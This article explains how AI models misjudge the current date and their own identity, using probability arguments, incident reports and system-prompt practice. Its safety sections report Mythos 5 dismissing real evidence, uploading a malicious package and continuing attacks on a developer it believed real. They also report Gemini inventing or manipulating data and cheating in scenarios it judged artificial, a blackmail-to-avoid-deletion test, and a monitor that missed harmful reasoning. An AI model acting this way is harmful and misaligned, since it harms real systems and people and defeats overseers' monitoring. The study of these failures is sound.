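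In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. One answer listed "future-dated timestamps (2026)" among its reasons. In another 1%, it argued that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and other sources were part of an artificial world because they all agreed that it was 2026. The researchers classed both arguments as invalid, the first because Mythos 5 was already in use in 2026. The model treated the year of its release as too late to be real, but it did not reject direct evidence of the release, since nobody had shown it the launch announcement.

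### The argument from unfamiliar news

Gemini's reasoning about the news can be set out in four steps:

1. My knowledge ends in 2024.
2. These pages describe things I have no record of.
3. Such pages are probably invented.
4. So this is a test.

The opening premise is nearly right, since Gemini 3 Pro's training cutoff is January 2025 and the pages did describe things it had no record of. The mistake is concluding that they are probably invented. Whether that follows depends on how likely a model is to find such pages in ordinary use.

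Let *s* be the chance that the model is in a simulation, as it would estimate it before reading the pages. Let *r* be the chance of finding such pages in real use, and suppose that a simulation always contains them. After reading the pages, the model should put the chance of a simulation at

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*).

Suppose *s* is 5%. A model that assumes it is still 2024 will think that genuine pages about 2026 are almost impossible. If it sets *r* at 0.1%, the result is

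0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98%.

A model that expects people to use it long after its cutoff might set *r* at 90%. The result is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%.

Both models start with the same probability that they are in a simulation, receive the same pages and calculate correctly. One ends with a probability close to 1 because it assumed the wrong date. The higher value of *r* is the realistic one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google released that model more than nine months after its training cutoff, so almost any search for current news would have returned something that was not in its training data.

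The model doesn't need to be sure of the date to avoid most of the error. If it allows a 20% chance that it is in use well after its cutoff, *r* becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 18%,

and the chance of a simulation falls from 98% to about 23%.

Assuming that a simulation always contains such pages also favors the suspicion, because many artificial tasks have nothing to do with recent news and others use older dates. If only half of simulations contained pages like these, the model with the realistic *r* would end at 2.8%, less suspicious than it was before reading them.

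Gemini compounded its error by counting the date in its prompt as additional evidence of a test. If it gave that date a 0.1% chance in real use as well, and treated it as independent of the pages, the odds of a simulation would rise from about 53 to 1 to about 53,000 to 1. But the date and the pages are not independent, because in a real conversation in February 2026, a prompt that gives the date will say February 2026, and a search for news will return pages from around then.

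Mythos 5's argument about sources that agree has a similar flaw. In the real 2026, independent sources practically always agree on the year. A simulation can't produce more agreement than that, so agreement can't be evidence for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against one. Mythos 5's argument only makes sense to a model that has already ruled out a real 2026 and is choosing between a careless fake and a careful one, since agreement favours the careful one.

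Even if the pages were invented, that would not mean the model was being tested, because ordinary searches also turn up satire, spam and fiction.

### When the suspicion is right

Models do encounter artificial environments, both in training and in tests. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that invents plausible results for an agent's tool calls. Evaluators compare these with what the real tools returned. A model that gets its search results from such a system would be right to suspect them.

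AISI also used invented tool results in a separate set of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning text that the tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models did so in less than 10%. Mythos 5 sometimes mistook invented results for real ones. In one case, it examined a security certificate that the simulator had made up, reasoned that no exercise could have a genuine one from GitHub, and concluded that it had reached the real site.

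Models can therefore be too suspicious or too trusting, and training them never to suspect a simulation would replace the first error with the second. How suspicious a model should be depends on the setting. In a cybersecurity exercise, a prior chance of 50% that the results are real might be reasonable. With *r* at 90%, pages about 2026 would raise that only to 53%, so the model needs other evidence.

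In real use, false alarms seem to be uncommon. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic contained reasoning about being in a simulation. Even a rate that low can matter when real conversations far outnumber simulated ones. If a model said it was in a simulation in 89% of simulated conversations and 0.76% of real ones, and 1% of its conversations were simulated, it would be right only about 54% of the times it said so. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different models and settings.

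A test can also contain true information. *FutureSim* (2026) gives agents real news articles, and on each simulated day they can read only those published by then. The researchers first tried a commercial search service with a date filter. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at that year's Winter Olympics, and the results revealed who had won a medal. The researchers then switched to a fixed collection of articles.

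A page about events after the stated date is good evidence that the date is staged. Gemini 3 Pro had no such evidence in February 2026, because its prompt and its search results were consistent. Even if it had been in a test like *FutureSim*, the news would still have been true, and an answer based on it would have been right. So Gemini's plan to answer as if the results were real was sensible, although it had no good reason to doubt them.

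### Possible causes

The best-supported cause is the wrong assumption about the date in the calculation. In the Stanford experiments, models often kept treating an old year as the present even when the prompt gave a new one. This explains why current news looks strange to a model, but not why the model concludes that it is in a test rather than that its knowledge is old. There are at least three proposed explanations for that conclusion, all of them conjectures in Gemini's case.

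*Training environments.* Developers train models on large numbers of artificial tasks, many with invented companies, people and dates. A model trained this way might start out thinking it is probably in another such task, which means a large *s* in the formula. Researchers at Google DeepMind think it plausible that Gemini is unusually inclined to see contrived settings as puzzles or role-play. They had no direct evidence of the cause, and they studied fictional scenarios, not news. Developers could test the idea by asking a model the same questions about recent events at several stages of its training.

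Training a model to resist prompt injection, in which web pages contain hidden commands meant to hijack an AI agent, might also make it distrust anything odd in its search results. This explanation is less convincing because, in the quoted passages of its reasoning, Gemini disputes dates and events and doesn't mention any commands. Still, learning to distrust attacks could have made it distrust facts as well.

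A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it often believes it is being tested, may read any surprise as part of the test. Gemini's comment on the vice president's broadcast fits this explanation, but the explanation is partly circular because the source of the general belief remains unknown. Evaluation awareness also covers several different beliefs. In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 suspected in only 2% of runs that it was being tested for alignment (whether it would behave as its developers intend), but it often thought that the services it was using might be artificial.

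Mythos 5 may also have believed it was in a simulation because that belief allowed it to carry on with its attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the developer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the developer simulated as it continued with the task, without evidence to justify the change. Anthropic examined three other incidents with its models and found a similar problem, which it calls "biased reasoning".

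Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. This explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro poorly, because treating the news as simulated made it no easier to answer the user.

### Why it matters for safety

Treating the news as fiction did little harm when Gemini was only answering questions. The belief matters more when a model can act, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. Google DeepMind found some evidence of this in a 2026 research update. Gemini sometimes took "undesired" actions even when it clearly treated a scenario as artificial in its reasoning text.

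The researchers used three public sets of tests. The first, ODCV-Bench (400 runs), has 40 settings in which a task conflicts with ethics. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records to pass an audit, but some data are missing and the model could invent them. In the second test (60 runs), the model had 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the hints after a wrong guess were false. It could cheat by opening the file with the answer, against its instructions. In the third (100 runs), the model played an AI agent that could blackmail an executive to avoid deletion.

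Another AI model read Gemini's full reasoning text and rated how clearly Gemini treated each scenario as artificial. Where the signs were clear, the judge model also recorded what Gemini thought the scenario was for. The table compares Gemini's rate of undesired actions under each belief with its overall rate.

| What Gemini thought the scenario was | Undesired actions |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as an attempt to make it break its rules | Fewer |
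| A test of its safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of its abilities | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

In these experiments, whether a model behaved better when it believed it was being tested depended on the kind of test it had in mind. In one run, Gemini wrote that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". A model that mistook the news of 2026 for a simulation might also make up events.

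The results show an association, but the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the beliefs caused the behaviour. Part of the difference may come from the tasks. The number game, for example, looks more like a puzzle than the patient records do, and it may also be more tempting to cheat at. Thinking that a scenario was a safety test didn't always prevent bad behaviour. In one ODCV-Bench run, Gemini called the scenario "a classic AI ethics test", then described it as "an incredibly clever puzzle" and manipulated the data anyway.

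These scenarios were artificial, so the actions harmed nobody, but Mythos 5 made the same kind of judgement about real systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the access was real. The model noticed signs that it was on the open internet but, according to CyberScoop, rejected that conclusion, citing a system date in 2026 as proof of a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems downloaded it in about an hour, TechSpot reported.

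The prompt gave Mythos 5 a good reason to expect a simulation, so the date was not the only cause. But the model should have given the date no weight, and it instead used the date to dismiss evidence that could have shown the prompt was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that in the AISI incident the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not have the same reason to expect a simulation.

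Giving a model the right date would remove one bad argument for dismissing real results, but the model might still dismiss them. In the AISI study, Mythos 5 cited the year in 12% of its answers about the developer. In 90%, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project, though many real programmers have such files. The researchers also added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

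This resembles the gap between the stated year and the implied year, but much more is at stake. A model can describe its situation correctly and still act as if the description were wrong. Even a model that holds the correct belief may behave badly. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems it was attacking were real and kept going, while a newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

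When a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation, its bad behaviour is also harder to detect. Developers often use automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of harmful intent, but the actions can look legitimate if the reasoning describes the target as part of an exercise. Anthropic found that the monitor it used to review transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning had justified it.

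## When search gives a model a false date or identity

Gemini 3 Pro and Mythos 5 doubted real evidence, but models also make the opposite mistake of accepting search results and drawing false conclusions from them about the date or themselves. A model can work out the date by comparing current web pages. Search is much less suited to finding the model's identity, because no public page shows which model is reading it.

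Suppose a model searches for news, and the newest page it gets has the date 11 March 2026. Unless that date is wrong, today is no earlier than 11 March. It is probably not much later either, because a search on a busy topic usually finds something from today or yesterday. Say that it does so 90% of the time. If the model searches on three topics and 11 March is the newest date each time, today can be 13 March or later only if all three searches missed the latest pages. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is

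0.1³ = 0.1%.

A few searches without a year in the query can therefore narrow the date to a day or two. Identity is different, because a search engine returns much the same pages whichever model sends the query. Suppose both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are in use, and a model wonders which of them it is. For a page announcing Gemini 3.1 Pro,

P(page | I am 3.1 Pro) / P(page | I am 3 Pro) = 1.

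The page may tell the model about a name it didn't know, but it gives no reason to prefer that name to the other.

### Statements that depend on who makes them

Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" *indexicals*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001) defines as expressions whose reference shifts from one utterance to another. "The latest model" works partly the same way, because it means the latest model *now*. In May 2024, "OpenAI's latest model" referred to GPT-4o, but it now refers to a different model.

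In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realising that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

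Replacing "I" with a name doesn't capture what he learned. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Perry makes the same point about time with the example of a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises that it starts *now*.

Perry uses "locating beliefs" to mean beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in a guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

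An earlier example, from Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), is even closer to a model with a search tool. Perry imagined Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, but however much he learns, he won't know who or where he is until he can connect those facts with himself and the place where he is standing. Similarly, a model can read on Google's website that Gemini 3 Pro has a training cutoff of January 2025, but this gives it a reason to search for newer information only if it believes that it is Gemini 3 Pro.

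Perry also imagined a man called Heimson who is convinced he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson is wrong when he thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", although Hume was right when he thought the same words. Kimi K2.5 was in Heimson's position when it introduced itself as Claude. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a user asked a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, how it would react to being told that it was a different model from the one it had claimed to be. It answered that its identity was "a property of my system" and not a belief that persuasion could change. This was partly right, because its weights determine which model it is, but they don't guarantee that its belief about this is correct. Kimi K2.5 gave a better answer in one run, when it admitted that it could not inspect its own weights to check.

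Philosophers still argue about how special indexicals (words such as "I" and "today") are. *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) defends Perry's view that some are essential. Search can give a model a false date or identity either way, because all models can read the same pages.

### A hypothetical search for the latest model

The following example is hypothetical. In early March 2026, developers can still use Gemini 3 Pro, but Google has already told them to move to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user asks Gemini 3 Pro which version it is. The system prompt doesn't include its name, so it searches for Google's latest Pro model. It finds an accurate page about Gemini 3.1 Pro, relies on it, and answers, "I am Gemini 3.1 Pro."

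Nothing went wrong with the query, the page or the model's trust in the page. The mistake is in the argument:

1. Google's latest Pro model is Gemini 3.1 Pro.
2. I am Google's latest Pro model.
3. So I am Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The search supplied the first premise, and the model assumed the second. Gemini 3 Pro could truthfully have said "I am Google's latest Pro model" when it was released in November 2025. By March 2026 the same sentence was false, although the model had not changed.

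A model might pick up this premise in training. When the user in the same thread asked Qwen3.5 Plus about its real name, it stopped claiming to be a Google model and introduced itself as "Qwen3.5, the latest large language model developed by Tongyi Lab". That description became outdated when Alibaba, Tongyi Lab's parent company, released Qwen3.6-Plus. If Qwen3.5 Plus then searched for the latest Qwen model, it would have to give up either its name or the claim to be the latest. Giving up the name would produce the error in the example.

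No well-documented case follows these steps exactly. The closest is from 2023, when OpenAI gave GPT-4 a browsing feature. In *New Web broswing GPT-4 thinks it is GPT-3*, a user reported that the model called itself GPT-3 and applied GPT-3's text-length limits. When the user asked whether it knew it was GPT-4, it replied that the most recent OpenAI model in its training data was GPT-3 and offered to search for anything newer, which didn't answer the question about its own identity.

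The user then pointed out that only GPT-4 had these features, and the model searched and agreed. This inference was sound because the model could see a browsing tool in its context, so if only GPT-4 had one, it had to be GPT-4. Such a clue stops working once a second model gets the same feature. Assuming that it was OpenAI's newest model would also have led to the right answer, but only because GPT-4 was the newest at the time.

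Web access alone did not correct the name. In *Plugins and web browsing enabled models say they're based on GPT-3*, another user complained that the versions with browsing or plugins gave the wrong name. Someone suggested in reply that OpenAI had trained the ordinary GPT-4 to identify its version but had not yet trained the browsing and plugin versions to do so.

A model has also reportedly given a name that was too new. In December 2023, users posted screenshots in which ChatGPT called itself "GPT-4.5-Turbo", which OpenAI had not announced. BGR's *Some ChatGPT Users Claim The Chatbot Identifies As GPT-4.5 Turbo If Asked* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce this that got GPT-4 instead. The cause was unclear, and nothing in the report shows that ChatGPT had searched. It may have made up a plausible name.

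### Grok 4's surname

In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler". xAI attributed the answer to a web search.

The story began with an earlier version, Grok 3, which replied publicly to posts on X. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By 8 July it was calling itself "MechaHitler", a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and it later described this as satire, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI paused its replies that evening (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*) and blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One encouraged it not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

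On 13 July, Riley Goodside posted the surname answer from Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4 that cost $300 a month. The prompt was "return your surname and no other text". Several other users reported the same result, according to TechIssuesToday (2025).

xAI published its explanation on 15 July, which Willison (2025) quotes. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include a record of the searches or the pages they returned.

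The dates make the account plausible. Grok 4's stated training cutoff was November 2024, and the incident happened five days before Goodside's post, so the model is very unlikely to have learned about it in training. The name almost certainly came from its context, and a search result is the obvious candidate.

Independent tests also showed Grok 4 searching for information about itself. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." It searched the web and X for Musk's views, then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok 4 looked for its own past statements. It found no recent posts by Grok on X, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine".

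Grok 4 responded differently when Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one". It ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments instead of the requested one-word answer. The system prompt began "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" and did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison's best guess was that the model could identify its maker and used the opinions of the company's owner, Musk, as a guide to its own. xAI later gave a similar explanation.

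Grok 4 was therefore not confused about its name or developer. If xAI's account is right, the surname error began when Grok 4 was asked a question with no true answer, and the prompt's instruction to give "no other text" left little room to say so. Earlier studies found that search makes models worse at declining such questions. Grok 4 then found true reports of what an earlier version of Grok had called itself, but it applied them to itself and treated an offensive joke as a surname.

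### What xAI changed

xAI responded with two additions to its prompts. One told Grok to base its opinions on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other covered questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences. It warned that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" for these, and told the model to "represent the identity you already know". It also told Grok to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably so that users couldn't get around the rule by requesting a search.

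The second addition deals directly with the surname. Grok won't find the meme if it doesn't search, and it is instructed not to adopt the meme if it finds it anyway. The rule suits Grok 4 because its system prompt already contains its name and developer.

The rule would be a bad one for a model that had learned the wrong name. If Kimi K2.5 believed that it was Claude, an instruction to represent the identity it already knew would reinforce the error. The rule is also broader than its reasoning supports, because the warning is about third-party sources but the rule discourages web searches in general, including searches of xAI's own documentation. That documentation could correctly answer a question about Grok 4's training cutoff or the length of text it can handle.

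The instruction to trust its own knowledge doesn't help Grok when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account. Grok said it was suspended because it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide. According to PC Gamer, Musk replied that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. The true reason could have been in X's internal records, but it wasn't in the model's weights or, at that point, on a public page.

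xAI also seems to have seen the new prompt as only a partial fix. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a note in the prompt on 13 July said that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". The note concerned Grok's habit of adopting Musk's opinions, so it is unclear whether the fix would also have covered questions about its identity.

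### A report about Google's AI Mode

In mid-2026, a user reported that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google Search, had identified itself as ChatGPT. According to the forum post, *Google AI's Most Deranged Bug Yet*, the chat began normally, and AI Mode said it would save the conversation in the user's history. It then described itself as a language model developed by OpenAI and showed a page from OpenAI's help centre inside the same answer. The user wrote that Google's activity log stored everything as one response.

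This is a single report, and its cause is unknown. When someone in the thread asked whether others had seen the same thing, only the original poster answered.

The OpenAI help page may have led AI Mode to misidentify itself as ChatGPT. The user complained that AI Mode had restored a deleted conversation, so the chat may have included a question about deleting chats, for which OpenAI's page would be a natural search result. On that page, "your chats" means chats with ChatGPT, and a model that took the phrase to mean the current conversation could conclude that it was ChatGPT. But the model might instead have misidentified itself first, as many models do without searching, and then looked for a page to match. The user's description of the activity log isn't enough to tell which happened, but the search query and the order of events might be.

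### AI Overviews and the year 2025

Google's AI Overviews got the year wrong in May 2025, even though search should do better on dates. These summaries, which appear above Google's ordinary search results, gave the year as 2024 when users searched for "Is it 2025?" Android Authority reported the error on 28 May, after several attempts that failed in different ways.

Google's AI Overview was giving the correct year by 30 May, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). A Google spokesperson said the company was working on an update "to address this type of issue" but did not explain the cause. The source cited beside the correct answer kept changing, which suggests that the answer no longer depended on any particular page. Google may have started supplying the date directly, but the changing sources could also have been ordinary variation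 in the results.

The error may have come from pages about 2025 written in 2024. In December 2024, someone could truthfully write that 2025 had not started yet, but the same sentence was false in May 2025. Perry's 1977 paper quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that to repeat today what somebody said yesterday using the word "today", a speaker has to replace that word with "yesterday". A model has to make the same kind of adjustment when it reads an old page.

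### Why "2027 is not next year" was a different error

In January 2026, several chatbots answered that 2027 was not next year. The answers below are from *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026).

| System | Current year it gave | First answer to whether 2027 is next year | Corrected itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, one answer | 2026 | No | No |
| AI Overviews, another answer | 2025, "as of early 2026" | No | No |
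| ChatGPT 5.2, free version | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3 | Not reported | Yes | Not needed |

Claude's answer shows most clearly that a wrong date was not the problem. Claude first denied that 2027 was next year. In the next sentence, it correctly gave the date as Thursday, 15 January 2026, and concluded that next year "would be 2027". It then noticed the contradiction and changed its answer. Searching for the date could not have helped, because Claude already had it.

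The error probably came from the order in which the model wrote its answer. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it reasons first, it may write "No" before working out the years. That "No" could reflect older text, since 2027 was two years away for anyone writing in 2025. Landymore's examples don't test this explanation.

The AI Overviews answers look more like a mixture of old and new material. One gave the current year as 2026, called 2027 "two years away", and then listed 2028 as next year and 2027 as the year after that. No single date would make all of this true. A sentence from a 2025 page with the current year inserted would explain the first two statements but not the list. The second answer, which gave the year as 2025 "as of early 2026", could have come from a similar mixture.

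### How published mistakes return in searches

Grok's surname is an example of a *feedback loop*. A model makes a mistake about itself, people write about it, and a later model finds their reports when it searches for its own name. People then write about the later model's answer too.

An early case involved Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. When a user asked how long it would be before Google shut it down, Bard replied that Google had already done so on 21 March. Its source was a joke on the discussion site Hacker News about Google closing the service within a year, according to Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023).

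Microsoft's Bing Chat soon repeated the claim and cited that article, despite the article's headline. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traced the claim from Bing back to the article, then to a tweet about Bard, then to Bard itself, and finally to the joke.

The fact that Bard was answering a question was better evidence than any web page about whether it had been shut down. A chatbot has to be running to reply "I have already been shut down", so the reply must be false. That it is running is one of the few facts about itself that a model can establish without a search, a system prompt or training on its own name.

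Bing's later answers show that a model can use a report of a mistake without repeating the mistake. After about a day, Bing declined to comment on whether Bard had closed. Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat* (2023) reported that Bing later answered correctly that Bard was still running and had made an error. Bing cited the same article for this answer as it had for the false one. That article contained both Bard's claim and the correction, so a correct answer depended on Bing separating what Bard had said from what was true.

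The same thing can happen with mistakes on other subjects. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews became notorious for recommending glue on pizza. In June, the feature gave the advice again and cited news articles about the original mistake, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024). 9to5Google found that Google had apparently switched off AI Overviews for that question soon afterwards.

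Mistakes about a model's identity are especially likely to turn up in search results because people rarely write about correct answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about its name and gets 99.9% of them right. If users post 1% of its 1,000 mistakes and one in a million of its correct answers, there will be ten posts about mistakes and roughly one about a correct answer. Around 91% of the posts would then show an error that occurs in only 0.1% of answers. A model that searches for what it usually calls itself would get a badly distorted sample of its answers.

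The model also has to decide whether a report is about itself, another version or another product with the same name. Many models have trouble with a much easier version of this task, recognising their own messages in a conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models on this, and only seven could do it. All seven had what the study calls a "self-index", an internal signal tied to the model's own role. Six others had the signal but didn't recognise their messages, and the remaining twelve had neither the signal nor the ability. Size did not reliably predict which models had the signal. Two models with 9 billion parameters had it in every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion didn't have it at all.

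A web page is harder for a model to judge than a conversation, where the software normally marks which messages come from the model. A news article about "Grok" may not specify the version. xAI's rule tries to avoid this problem by keeping Grok away from such pages, but the pages can also enter a later model's training data, which a rule about searching doesn't prevent.

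## What a model should believe, and how developers can help

xAI tried to protect Grok from false claims about itself by telling it to rely on what it already knew. That works only if the model's existing beliefs are sound. A model with no clock and no search tool can't know today's date, but it can estimate it much better than Gemini 2.5 did when it insisted on 2024.

### Estimating the date without a clock

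The date of any conversation is the sum of three parts:

date of use = training cutoff + delay before release + time since release.

Gemini 3 Pro has a cutoff in January 2025 and was released on 18 November 2025. If people use it evenly over the year after release, about 12% of its use falls in 2025 (44 of 365 days) and 88% in 2026. The average use comes in May 2026, about 16 months after the cutoff. Without other evidence of the date, the model should answer that it is probably 2026.

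Google actually withdrew the model from its developer services on 9 March 2026, after less than four months. About 40% of that shorter period fell in 2025, and its midpoint was in January 2026. The best guess for the year is still 2026, but with a probability of 60%.

Gemini 3 Pro could not have learned its own release date from data that ended in January 2025. If it had assumed a delay of five months, a year of use would have run from July 2025 to June 2026, and the two years would have been equally likely. The assumed delay strongly affects the choice between 2025 and 2026, but it can't make 2024 possible, because the training data already run into 2025. Models tend to place their cutoff too early, so a model that answers 2024 has probably misjudged its cutoff as well and should move its estimate later.

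### How long release takes

Delays vary widely, even within one company. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* list the same cutoff for two models released eight months apart. Recent Claude models have had shorter delays, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. *Claude Fable 5.1* also gives the cutoff for Claude Opus 5. The release date below for Claude Opus 5 is the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests. The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its release date comes from a third-party catalogue, LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026), which notes that only a limited set of organisations had access at first.

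| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.0 |
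| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 |

The delays are counted from the end of the cutoff month, and the median is a little over four months. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table uses the general release date, although people were already using Gemini 2.5 in early April. A model that knows nothing about its own release could reasonably assume a delay of four or five months and allow for up to a year.

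Even a short delay doesn't make the cutoff year a safe guess. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027. If people used it evenly until then, only a third of its use would fall in 2026 and two-thirds in 2027. But as of December 2026, all of its use has been in 2026, so a model that guessed 2027 from this estimate would be wrong. The estimate covers the whole period of service, so it can't be used to work out the date on a particular day.

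How long a model stays in service is also uncertain. In September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but it still planned to run them until further notice. Their January 2025 cutoff was already twenty months old. Many users switch when a newer model comes out, so the average use comes earlier than it would if use were spread evenly over the model's time in service.

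### Expecting unknown successors

The same reasoning applies to versions. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Google released nine general-purpose Gemini models after Gemini 3 Pro, not counting those for images, speech, video or robotics. A model trained on earlier data can't know their names, but it can expect that newer models exist.

Suppose it expects a much slower pace, with one new model every five months on average and releases at random times. The chance that sixteen months pass without a single release is then

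e^(−16/5) ≈ 4%.

So a model should be about 96% confident that its developer has released something it has never heard of. When a user mentions an unfamiliar version, the model should also consider how often people ask about versions that don't exist. If one in twenty such questions is about an invented version, the version is real 95% of the time. It is then much better to answer "I don't know that model, but it probably came out after my training" than to call the version fictional.

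A model should be more confident about its developer and family than about its exact version. Lehr and colleagues found that four reasoning models nearly always gave the right family and never gave their exact names. A Claude model whose prompt doesn't name it could say that it is Claude, made by Anthropic, and that it may be newer than any version it can name. The same approach would not work for Kimi K2.5, which sometimes got even its developer wrong.

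### Why a best guess is better than a refusal

A model that refuses to name the year to avoid getting it wrong may still use the wrong year, such as 2024, when it writes a search query, dates a log entry or works out somebody's age.

We can compare different answers by their *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The scores below are averages for Gemini 3 Pro, assuming 12% of its use falls in 2025 and 88% in 2026.

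| Belief about the year | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Certainly 2024 | 2.00 |
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 equally likely | 0.67 |
| Certainly 2026 | 0.24 |
| 12% for 2025 and 88% for 2026 | 0.21 |

Treating all three years as equally likely is far better than being certain of 2024, but it ignores information the model has. Most of the remaining improvement comes from choosing the right year. Stating exact probabilities adds little to the score, but keeping some doubt gives the model a reason to check the year.

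A good answer might be, "It's probably 2026, but I can't see a clock. If the exact date matters, you may want to check it." If the model has a search tool, it should check for itself.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can remove much of this uncertainty with a few lines in the system prompt, but most do not publish theirs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts as of November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published any for their leading models.

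Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the model's prompt of 9 November 2026. Several parts of the prompt address errors described earlier.

| What Anthropic puts in the prompt | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| The model's name, Claude Opus 5 | Naming an older version |
| The names of the newest Claude models | Denying that newer models exist |
| The current date, next to the May 2026 cutoff | Taking the end of training for the present |
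| An instruction on claims about later events | Dismissing true news as false |
| A notice about one event after the cutoff | Denying that particular event |
| A warning that users can switch models | Treating another model's earlier messages as mistakes |

Anthropic asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would, as it did in its 2024 prompt for Claude Haiku 3. The prompt also gives today's date, so the model can calculate how much time has passed since the cutoff. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the same wording in the prompt for Fable 5.1, with the date only a few lines from the end. He thinks the date is there because of caching. The software can reuse its work on the fixed text before the date, so it makes sense to put the date as late as possible.

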